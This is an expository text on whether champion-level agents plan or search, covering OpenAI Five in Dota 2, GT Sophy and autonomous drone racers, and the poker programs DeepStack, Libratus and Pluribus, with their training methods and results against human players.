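OpenAI researchers carried out part of this test on OpenAI Five, an agent that beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. They trained small networks to predict future events from the agent's internal state, but didn't alter that state to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. Like AlphaStar, OpenAI Five played in real time without search, although a separate program used search to choose its characters before many of its games.

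### The game and the network

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Towers guard the three lanes between the bases, and computer-controlled units called creeps march along these lanes. Players earn gold, partly by killing creeps, and spend it on items that strengthen their heroes. Each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.

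Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per hero in a 45-minute game (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). At each decision, it receives no picture, only about 16,000 numbers that encode up to 189 units, including their positions and health, along with the heroes' abilities and items.

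An action has up to four parts: what to do, which of the next four frames to do it on, which unit to target, and a point on a 9×9 grid. An attack needs a target unit but no point, while some spells need both. In the games against the champions, the average number of available actions ranged from 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero.

Five copies of one network control the five heroes. The network has 159 million parameters, most of them in an LSTM that serves as its memory. The copies share parameters but keep separate memories, and an extra input identifies the hero each one controls. The program samples each action from the network's output probabilities and never simulates what might follow.

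### Self-play and shaped rewards

OpenAI Five started from random parameters and learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. Like the DRC's training method, PPO makes an action more probable when it brings more reward than the network predicted, but PPO also limits how much one update can change the policy. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it wouldn't lose the ability to beat them.

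A reward for winning alone gives little guidance on which of 20,000 decisions were good. The researchers therefore also rewarded events that Dota players generally consider useful. Winning earned 5 points, destroying a tower 2.25 to 4.5 and each unit of gold 0.006, while dying cost 1 point. They subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. They also controlled how much the heroes shared their rewards:

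$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the team average and τ is a setting called "team spirit". Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the others nothing. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 3.8 points and each teammate 0.3. With τ at 1, each of the five heroes receives 1 point. The researchers raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, because individual rewards made it easier to learn basic skills first. In a small experiment that rewarded only the final result, the agent still learned to beat a scripted bot consistently, but it needed much more practice.

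OpenAI Five reached champion level without imitating human games, whereas AlphaStar was weaker than a beginner's bot when it trained without them. But OpenAI Five's developers supplied their own knowledge of Dota through the rewards and through scripts that decided which items to buy. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar learned comparable decisions, such as the order in which to construct buildings, using human replays.

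### Ten months of training

OpenAI Five trained for about 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. By the match against the champions, it had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. This figure covers only the updates to the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing actions in them. According to OpenAI (2019), the agent played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years in total.

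During those months, the game's publisher changed the rules and the researchers changed the network. They didn't want to start again each time, so they transferred the old parameters to the new version, a process they called surgery. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and a new version of the game requires extra inputs x′. The researchers extended the weights with zeros:

$$\hat y = \begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x \\ x' \end{bmatrix} = Wx = y$$

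The agent therefore played exactly as before, and further training could change the zeros to useful values. Some changes, such as new game rules, allowed only an approximate transfer. The team performed over 20 surgeries and moved to a new version of Dota eight days before the championship match.

Surgery saved time but probably limited the agent's final strength. After the match, the researchers trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about 20% of the compute used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Rerun also benefited from what the team had learned about training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of surgery.

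### From the 2018 defeats to the world champions

| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost | How the teams got their heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Draft; the audience chose for OpenAI Five in the loss |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Draft |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Set by a third party |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 | Set by a third party |
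| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Two preset, one draft |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | One preset, one draft, two with identical teams |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Draft, once in reverse |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Draft |

The two defeats on 22 and 23 August took place at The International, the game's world championship. Until days before the event, each of OpenAI Five's heroes had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, so the heroes could keep attacking while healing items arrived. At the championship, each team had a single courier that could be killed, and OpenAI Five had trained under this rule for less than a week. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) nevertheless attributes the losses to insufficient training, bugs and the remaining scripts. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, both human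 teams also spent time trapping OpenAI Five's heroes in places the agent hadn't learned to escape.

OpenAI credits the later wins mainly to eight times more training compute. OG had won The International in 2018, although Irpan (2019) noted in a blog post that one ranking placed the team 11th at the time of the match. The match's two games are a small sample, but they completed a run of 12 straight wins against four professional teams, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

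### The restrictions

OpenAI Five only played a restricted version of Dota 2. Both teams had to choose from 17 of the 117 heroes and play without four items and effects that let a player control several units at once. Professionals therefore couldn't surprise the agent with most of the heroes they knew. OpenAI had tried to expand the pool to 25, but the agent played the new heroes only at the level of the top 5% of players, which was too weak for a professional match.

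Scripts also chose which items to buy, which abilities to improve and which items to keep ready for use, and they controlled the courier. They were probably a handicap overall, since a fixed plan can't respond to the opponent, but they also meant the agent didn't have to learn to make those decisions.

The interface gave OpenAI Five some advantages. The system received all the visible information at every decision, while a person has to move the camera and click on units to find it. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, slightly shorter than the 250 milliseconds typical of people in simple visual tests. People probably react more slowly during a Dota game.

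### The hero draft

Before an ordinary game, the teams take turns choosing heroes. This draft matters because some heroes work well together or counter particular opponents. OpenAI Five trained with randomly selected teams of heroes and never learned to draft. But the network had an extra output that estimated the probability of winning, and at the start of a game this estimate depended mostly on the heroes.

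With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five. The researchers ran the network on the first few frames of a game with each of them and stored its estimates. A program then worked backwards from complete line-ups to find the best choice at every point in the draft:

$$W(d)=\begin{cases} p(d) & \text{if both teams are complete}\\ \max_h W(d+h) & \text{if OpenAI Five chooses next}\\ \min_h W(d+h) & \text{if the opponents choose next}\end{cases}$$

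Here d is the list of choices so far, h is an available hero and p is the network's estimate for a complete line-up. Suppose each team has one choice left, OpenAI Five goes first, and three heroes remain. If it takes hero A, its estimated chance of winning is 60% or 45%, depending on which hero the opponents take. Hero B gives 55% or 52%, and hero C gives 65% or 50%. The program takes B because its lower estimate, 52%, is higher than the lower estimates for A and C.

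The drafting method is decision-time search by the definition used here, because code outside the network considers each available choice, the opponents' replies and every continuation to the end of the draft. In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) wrote that its agents did not use search, which was accurate then. By August, the team had added drafting, and OpenAI (2018) described the method as a tree search. The complete system that beat OG therefore used search, but only during the draft. After that, the policy network and the scripts made all its decisions.

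The search could cover every possible draft, so its weak point was the network's estimates, which came from self-play and predicted who would win if OpenAI Five controlled both teams. A hero that people play differently from OpenAI Five, such as Riki, whom OG picked in the first game, may be stronger or weaker than the estimates suggest. OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning was 52.8% at the start of that draft. It rose to 65.1% after OG's first pick and further after the next two, but it is unknown how much of this advantage was real against human players.

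In August 2018, the network estimated its chance of winning at 95% after the first draft and 76.2% after the second, and it won both games. When the audience deliberately gave it a poor team for the third game, its estimate dropped to 2.9% and it lost. The draft clearly matters, but OpenAI Five could also beat professionals without it. Five of its 12 consecutive wins came in games with preset or identical teams. The OG match allows no such comparison because both games began with a draft.

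Search during play would have been much harder, since the game engine takes milliseconds to simulate each frame and OpenAI Five makes a new decision every 133 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues do not report testing it. The closest evidence is the later StarCraft II agent, which gained 153 points from MCTS but was far from champion level.

### How human teams won in the Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five online, in an event called Arena. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. These wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some of them right after a bad draft. Without those games, the win rate is 99.0%.

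Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won any games, and one of them won ten in a row. According to ONE Esports, that team's players spread out across the lanes and attacked buildings while avoiding large fights. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before the creeps reached the team's own base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near. They used invisibility to escape and bought items that damage buildings quickly. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient once they had exposed it.

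The tactic exploited the heroes' tendency to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came, which Berner and colleagues had noticed early in the project. They began assigning heroes to random lanes in training and penalising them for leaving, though a later test showed little benefit from this. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so a successful team could repeat its approach.

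Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat in *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that works on scripted bots. This fairly describes four days of human attempts, but later attacks on KataGo by programs trained to find its weaknesses show that a high win rate against people doesn't rule out a serious flaw.

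### Evidence of planning

Berner and colleagues convert the discount factor γ used in training into a horizon in game time:

$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

T, the time between decisions, is 0.133 seconds. A reward t seconds away keeps about e^(−t/H) of its value, where H is the horizon in seconds. Over the project, the researchers raised the horizon from one minute to 14 minutes. A reward ten minutes away keeps 4% of its value with a three-minute horizon and 49% with a 14-minute horizon.

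To test the effect of horizon length, OpenAI took a skilled agent with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons made it stronger, up to the longest tested (between 6 and 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller. The agent can therefore learn behaviour that pays off minutes later. It can do this without representing its future actions, because its value output can learn that positions with fewer enemy towers tend to lead to wins, and training then favours actions that produce such positions. The longest horizon wasn't essential, since Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of only six minutes.

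Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the LSTM's state. They trained small networks, similar to the probes used on Leela, to predict events such as a hero helping to destroy a particular tower. The target at time t was

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t)$$

where x is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. With the discount they chose, a tower certain to fall in one minute has a target of about 0.61. An output of 0.61 could therefore also mean an uncertain event that is closer.

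The predictions often identified targets 30 to 90 seconds in advance, and networks from later in training allowed earlier predictions. In the first game against OG, they pointed to the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, they pointed to a tower in the enemy base, then dropped when an opposing hero arrived to defend it.

This is stronger evidence of forecasting than of planning, although Raiman and colleagues call it evidence of planning. The same method also predicted which of OpenAI Five's buildings the enemy would destroy and when its heroes were about to die, and the agent presumably planned neither. When five heroes walk towards a tower, an observer can also easily predict an attack without knowing anyone's plans. The researchers report no comparison with a probe given only the current observations. Win predictions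 are even weaker evidence of planning. When networks from Rerun processed the first OG game, their estimates came to resemble those of the agent that had played it.

Two predictions influenced OpenAI Five's choices through outside code. The drafting program used the estimated chance of winning, and the item scripts used a forecast of each hero's wealth to decide who should buy items for the team. Raiman and colleagues didn't alter the LSTM's state to test whether the policy network used the information in the tower predictions when it chose an action. In later experiments on Sokoban, Bush and colleagues redirected a recurrent agent by making similar changes. Their results show that a network can use a stored plan without search, but not that OpenAI Five did.

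## Racing: GT Sophy and autonomous drones

Engineers commonly control autonomous cars and drones with programs that recompute a short plan many times a second, and researchers have tested learned policies against these planners on the same track. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five have no similar comparison, because no champion-level StarCraft II or Dota 2 agent searches while it plays.

### What GT Sophy sees and does

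Gran Turismo is a series of PlayStation racing games with realistic physics. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, Sony's agent for the game. Ten times a second, its policy network outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for the throttle or brake. Acting more often, up to 60 times a second, did not substantially improve its performance.

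The network receives the car's velocity and acceleration, the load and slip of each tyre, and the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars. It also receives 60 points along each edge of the track and along its centre line. The points spread out as the car speeds up, so they always cover about the next six seconds of driving. The agent is therefore given the shape of the road ahead, but has to learn how its car and its opponents will behave on it.

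GT Sophy learned with quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), a model-free method. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates the future reward after each action. The critic doesn't predict a single average. It predicts 32 quantiles, which describe how good or bad the outcome might turn out to be. The training target for quantile i is

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\gamma^{j-1}r_{t+j} + \gamma^N\bigl[Z_i(s_{t+N},a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s_{t+N})\bigr]$$

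The sum contains the rewards the agent received over the next N = 7 steps, or 0.7 seconds. Z_i is the critic's estimate of the rewards after that, and the last term rewards the actor for keeping some randomness in its actions. Without the quantiles, the agent would not have beaten the best human lap on one of the three test tracks. The discount γ is 0.9896. Under the formula used for OpenAI Five, this gives a horizon of just under ten seconds, compared with 14 minutes in Dota 2.

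### Learning to race fairly

The main reward was for progress along the track, with penalties for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing grip. With these alone, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a pass. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them.

Sportsmanship was harder to specify, because human stewards judge collisions by context. When the researchers tried to penalize only collisions that were the agent's fault, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The final version of GT Sophy received a penalty for every collision, whoever caused it, and a larger one for hitting a car from behind.

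Self-play also prepared the agent poorly for racing people. A human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than GT Sophy would, and an agent used to racing copies of itself runs into the back of the human's car. The researchers mixed earlier agents and the game's slower built-in drivers into the training races. They also set up situations that rarely arise on their own, such as following an opponent closely on a long straight, where the reduced air resistance makes passing possible. Simple controllers kept the opponent on a chosen side of the road, so the agent had to learn to pass on both sides.

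### The 2021 races

In July 2021, three leading players tried to beat GT Sophy's lap times, with a "ghost" of its car on screen that they could learn from.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | GT Sophy's lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

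Gallo later improved to 114.181 seconds, faster than the lap that had beaten him. GT Sophy's reaction time of under 30 milliseconds doesn't explain its speed, since versions retrained with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, about the reaction time of an athlete, still achieved superhuman laps at Maggiore.

Four top Japanese players also raced as a team against four GT Sophy cars, with points for each finishing position and double points at Sarthe. The humans won 86–70 on 2 July. Wurman and colleagues then improved the training and the mix of opponents, enlarged the network, and adjusted some inputs and rewards. GT Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104–52. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is impossible to tell from the scores which mattered most. A committee also chose the final policies from thousands of saved versions, with the help of test drivers. At Sarthe,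 the program started with a policy that was good at crowded starts and switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres. The leading GT Sophy car still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered to win.

GT Sophy's remaining weaknesses were tactical. It passed at the first opportunity on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough room to pass it back. A planner that simulated the rest of the straight might have waited. GT Sophy also fought to pass cars that would soon have to slow down to serve a penalty. Search might not have helped there, because the inputs the researchers list for other cars don't include pending penalties.

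### Racing from a camera image

GT Sophy depends on exact track and opponent data that a real car would struggle to obtain. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses exact data only during training. It drives from a camera view and sensors on the car, and it beat the best humans in time trials.

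*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended this to races with opponents. The policy network has a memory because other cars can block the view, and its image input is only 64×64 pixels. Starting last on three tracks against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, the agent consistently finished first. It also outperformed a human champion given the same task, though the two never raced each other. The built-in drivers plan ahead at every step, but they are meant for ordinary players, so beating them is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against the best possible planner.

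### Swift

Drone racing is a stronger test of planning. Pilots steer small quadcopters through a series of gates at over 100 km/h, using video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that uses only its own camera, motion sensor and computer. A perception system estimates where the drone is. A policy network with two layers of 128 nodes then turns this estimate and the position of the next gate into a desired thrust and rotation, and a conventional controller sets the motors. The policy trained for 50 minutes in simulation. The researchers then made the simulator more realistic with data from about 50 seconds of real flight and continued training.

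Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, all champions. Fifteen wins in 25 races is weak evidence of superiority, since a pilot evenly matched with its opponents would win at least 15 about 21% of the time. Swift's times are better evidence of its speed. It flew the fastest race by half a second and had a lower average lap time. Swift lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. It has no information about its opponent, so it takes the same risks whether it is ahead or behind. It also never learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do.

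In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with a planner that followed a precomputed fastest path. The planner set the best lap time when its physics model and position data were exact, but it couldn't complete a lap with noisy position data or more realistic aerodynamics. Two learned policies trained without Swift's flight data also failed in those conditions.

### Why the learned policy beat the planners

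Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, investigated the reason for such differences. Their planners use model predictive control (MPC), a form of optimal control that repeats three steps throughout the flight:

1. Measure the drone's current state, x₀.
2. Use a model of the drone, f, to find the sequence of commands u with the lowest total cost c over the next N steps:

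$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\; c(x_N)+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}c(x_k,u_k), \qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+\Delta t\,f(x_k,u_k)$$

3. Carry out only the first command, then start again from the state the drone has actually reached.

This is decision-time search over continuous commands, with a numerical optimizer in place of a tree. TD-MPC2 is similar but uses a learned model. Calculating the fastest complete lap for a racing drone takes hours, so the planners prepare a route beforehand and use MPC to follow it in flight. In trajectory tracking, the drone aims to be at a particular point on the route at each moment. Contouring control leaves the timing to the controller, which balances progress along the route against distance from it.

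The learned policy has no route. Its reward at each step is

$$r_k=\lVert g_k-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g_k-p_k\rVert-0.01\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert$$

where g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. If the drone moves from 5.0 to 4.8 metres from the gate while rotating at 5 radians per second, it earns 0.20 − 0.05, or 0.15. A crash costs 10 points.

The table gives average lap times and, in brackets, the share of successful runs. The basic simulator uses the model that all three methods relied on, with random variation and a delay added.

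| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic simulator | 4.92 s (44%) | 5.03 s (76%) | 5.14 s (100%) |
| Realistic simulator | None finished (0%) | 5.34 s (20%) | 5.26 s (100%) |
| Real drone | None finished (0%) | 5.54 s (50%) | 5.35 s (85%) |

The planners were faster where their model was nearly right, but they left almost no margin for error. A drone already at full thrust can't catch up after falling behind its route. Engineers had earlier made both planners reliable on real drones, but only by having the drones fly more cautiously, with laps of 6.12 and 5.8 seconds.

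Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it optimized a better objective, not because it was a better optimizer. To test the two explanations, they first trained a policy to follow the same route as MPC with the same cost function. The policy followed the route less accurately than MPC, and both controllers failed in the realistic simulator. The researchers then used one learning algorithm to train two policies, one to follow the route and one to progress towards the gates. In the realistic simulator, the route-following policy failed and the gate-progress policy passed every gate.

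The experiment supports this well. It also controls for another advantage of the learned policy, the option of training with random changes to drag and thrust, because neither policy in the second comparison was trained that way. But the result concerns planners that follow a prepared route, not looking ahead in general. Standard MPC solvers can't handle the gate-progress objective, but a different kind of planner, which the study didn't test, might be able to, perhaps by evaluating the end of each short plan with a learned value network.

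With a more powerful drone and ten minutes of training, the learned policy also set faster laps than the three champions who raced Swift. Unlike Swift, it had the advantage of near-perfect position data from cameras around the arena.

### Races in 2025 and 2026

MonoRace, a drone system from Delft University of Technology, beat human pilots at a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi using one camera and one motion sensor. Tom's Hardware's *AI drone beats human champions for the first time at Abu Dhabi* reports that its network commands the motors directly, without the conventional controller that Swift uses. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that MonoRace sends 500 commands a second and flew two laps in 16.56 seconds. Its control network learned in a fast physics simulator without images, because a separate system estimates the drone's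 position.

Human pilots won the next contest in January 2026, when MinChan Kim beat a drone from the TII Racing team in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was 4–4 when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost immediately, another spun off course, and only one completed the course cleanly. These failures suggest that speed on an empty track is no longer the main difficulty.

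### When planning ahead adds little

Racing suits a searchless policy partly because a mistake in a corner usually loses time within seconds, so training doesn't have to connect an action to a distant result. The agent also receives a reward for progress at every step, whereas rewards are rare in Acrobot, the task that gained most from search in the MuZero experiments. Finally, a policy can practise in a simulator for millions of steps before the race, while a planner needs a model simple enough to solve before the next command is due.

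A fixed track also helps, because the same corners return every lap and training has to cover far fewer situations than in a board game such as Hex. The races don't test how these policies would drive on a track they hadn't trained on, where planning might be more useful.

The racing results also leave open what search would add to a strong policy. Neither GT Sophy nor Swift raced with an added planner, so racing has no equivalent of the chess and Go results that compare the same network with and without search. Search would most likely help with decisions that depend on other drivers, such as when to pass or whether to protect a lead, but the planner would need a good model of those drivers. It is also unclear whether the networks plan internally. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift takes tighter turns because it optimizes over a longer timescale than human pilots, who plan about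 one gate ahead. As with OpenAI Five, training with a long horizon could produce this behaviour without any internal plan.

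## Poker: why the winning programs solved subgames during play

Agents without search have beaten champions at Dota 2 and drone racing, but the first programs to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, all relied on search. These were DeepStack, from a group led by the University of Alberta, and Libratus and Pluribus, both built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University.

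In the two-player game, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four betting rounds. Players may fold, call or raise by almost any amount. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two forced bets. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand and that professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin.

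### Why a position has no fixed value

Search in chess or Go stops at some depth and estimates the value of the position there. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, shows that this can fail with hidden information, even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose player 1 chooses in secret and player 2 chooses next. If player 2 picks each option a third of the time, all three of player 1's choices are worth zero. A search one move deep therefore rates them equally and may always play rock, which player 2 can beat every time by switching to paper.

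The random strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, exploitability measures how far a strategy σ falls short of equilibrium:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = u(\sigma^*) - u(\sigma, \text{BR}(\sigma))$$

Here u is the player's average result, σ* is the equilibrium and BR(σ) is the opponent's best response to σ. Always playing rock has an exploitability of one point per round, while the random strategy has none.

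*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin toss to show why a program can't solve part of an imperfect-information game in isolation. Player 1 sees the coin and can sell it, which on average earns her $0.50 if it landed heads and costs her $0.50 if tails. If she plays on instead, player 2 guesses the side. She loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

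Let q be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. Playing on is then worth 1 − 2q to player 1 with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. Since she takes the better option each time, her average result is

$$V(q)=\tfrac12\max(0.5,\;1-2q)+\tfrac12\max(-0.5,\;2q-1)$$

This is lowest, at zero, when q is 25%. If selling paid $0.50 for tails and lost $0.50 for heads, the best q would be 75%. The best way to guess depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling, even though the guessing game itself is the same in both cases.

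The part of the game after player 1 plays on is a subgame. In poker, a subgame is everything that can follow a given sequence of bets and shared cards. Suppose player 2 has a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. It is based on player 1 playing on three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Under the blueprint, player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits $1.

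The simplest way for player 2 to improve his guesses is to assume that player 1 follows the blueprint. Under that assumption, the coin is heads 60% of the time when she plays on, so he should always guess heads. But she can then sell whenever the coin lands heads and play on whenever it lands tails. Researchers call this method unsafe solving because the new strategy can be worse than the blueprint.

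Safe solving gives player 1 an imaginary option to skip the subgame and take what she could have earned in it against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Player 2 looks for a strategy that makes entering the subgame no better for her than taking this payoff, with either coin result. Any q from 50% to 75% meets this condition. Maxmargin, a method that maximizes her smallest loss from entering, picks 62.5%.

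| Player 2's strategy | Guesses heads | Player 1's best average result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Blueprint | 50%, with forfeits | $0.50 |
| Safe solving (Maxmargin) | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Optimal | 25% | $0 |

Better payoffs for the imaginary option give a better answer. If the payoffs were player 1's results against optimal play, which are $0.50 with heads and −$0.50 with tails, only a q of 25% would satisfy both. Libratus uses estimates of these results as the payoffs.

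### Computing a blueprint

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve in full. Programs therefore solve a smaller version, called an abstraction. Bet abstraction allows only a few bet sizes and rounds any others, for example treating a bet of $101 as $100. Card abstraction groups similar hands into one "bucket" and treats them identically.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus groups hands. Its blueprint keeps every hand separate in the first two rounds. It groups the 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million buckets, and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million.

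The program then computes a strategy by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a form of self-play. After each simulated hand, it calculates how much more or less each action would have earned than the strategy's average result, and adds that difference to the action's "regret". For example, a player might call or fold with equal probability when calling would win 100 chips and folding would win nothing. The average is 50, so the regret for calling rises by 50 and the regret for folding falls by 50. The program then chooses actions with higher regret more often. In two-player games of this kind, the average strategy over all iterations approaches an equilibrium.

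A blueprint is usually a table rather than a network, but a program that only looks up its moves in that table still plays without search, as the agents above do.

### Libratus

Libratus improves on its blueprint during play:

1. In the first two rounds, it normally plays from the blueprint and rounds unlisted bets to a nearby size.
2. When the third round begins, it sets up the rest of the game with every hand separate.
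3. For each hand the opponent might hold, it adds an imaginary option worth what the blueprint expects that hand to earn. It raises this payoff for hands that a sensible opponent would have folded earlier, so the solution can concentrate on more plausible ones.
4. It solves this enlarged subgame with a faster version of CFR and plays the result.
5. If the opponent then bets an unlisted amount, it solves a new subgame that includes that exact bet. Repeating this as the hand proceeds is called nested solving.

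If the estimates in step 3 are wrong by at most Δ, the final strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest achievable by changing these subgames. Overnight, Libratus also computed responses to bet sizes that its human opponents had often used but its blueprint lacked, so they had less chance to exploit the same gaps again.

### DeepStack and Pluribus

DeepStack has no blueprint. It remembers only the probability of each hand it could hold, given its own play so far, and a value for each hand the opponent could hold. It solves the game again before every action, a method called continual re-solving:

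1. It builds a tree from the actual pot and cards, with a few bet sizes for each player. In the first two rounds, the tree stops at the end of the round.
2. It runs 1,000 or more iterations of CFR on the tree, using the opponent's stored values as imaginary options.
3. Where the tree stops, a network estimates the value of every possible hand for both players.
4. DeepStack draws an action from the resulting probabilities, updates what it remembers and discards the strategy.

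The network's input includes the probabilities of all the hands each player could hold, because the values depend on them. These probabilities change with every iteration, so the program must run the network again each time. Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that public information is necessary and sufficient context for computing such values. A search therefore has to evaluate all the deals consistent with the visible cards and bets together, not one at a time.

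If DeepStack's network error is below ε and it runs T iterations, its exploitability is provably below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The proof doesn't cover the version that played people, because that version considers only a few bet sizes.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) introduced a way to stop the search early with less computation. At the depth limit, the opponent chooses among several strategies for the rest of the game. In the rock-paper-scissors example, player 2 could choose between always playing rock, paper or scissors, without seeing player 1's choice. If player 1 always plays rock, player 2 can choose paper, which gives player 1 a value of −1. The search therefore favors varying player 1's choice.

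The program, Modicum, creates these alternatives by distorting its blueprint. For one that folds more, it multiplies the probability of folding by ten, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to one. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, the new strategy folds 53%, calls 32% and raises 16%. Other versions favour calling or raising.

Pluribus extends the method to six players, each of whom can choose a strategy at the depth limit. It generally plays from its blueprint only in the first betting round. With more than two players, CFR may not reach an equilibrium, and a player using an equilibrium strategy can still lose. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong players consistently rather than to approximate an equilibrium.

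ReBeL, from 2020, combined search with self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Its networks learned from situations that arose when it played against itself using search, whereas DeepStack's had learned from randomly generated poker situations. ReBeL still used search during play after training.

### Results against professionals

| | DeepStack | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November–December 2016 | January 2017 | June 2019 |
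| Opponents | 33 professionals, one at a time | 4 two-player specialists, one at a time | 15 professionals, five at a time |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Win rate (mbb per hand) | 486 ± 40 | 147 ± 77 | 48 |
| Computation before play | About 1.5 million core hours, plus GPU time | About 3 million core hours | 12,400 core hours |
| Hardware during play | One graphics card | 1,200 processor cores | Two processors |

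The programs can't be ranked by their win rates. DeepStack's opponents weren't specialists in the two-player game, and only 11 completed the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. DeepStack won 394 mbb per hand against those 11, but it won only 70 ± 119 against the best of them, which could be luck. Its overall win rate was calculated with a method that removes much of the luck of the cards, and without this correction it was 492 ± 220.

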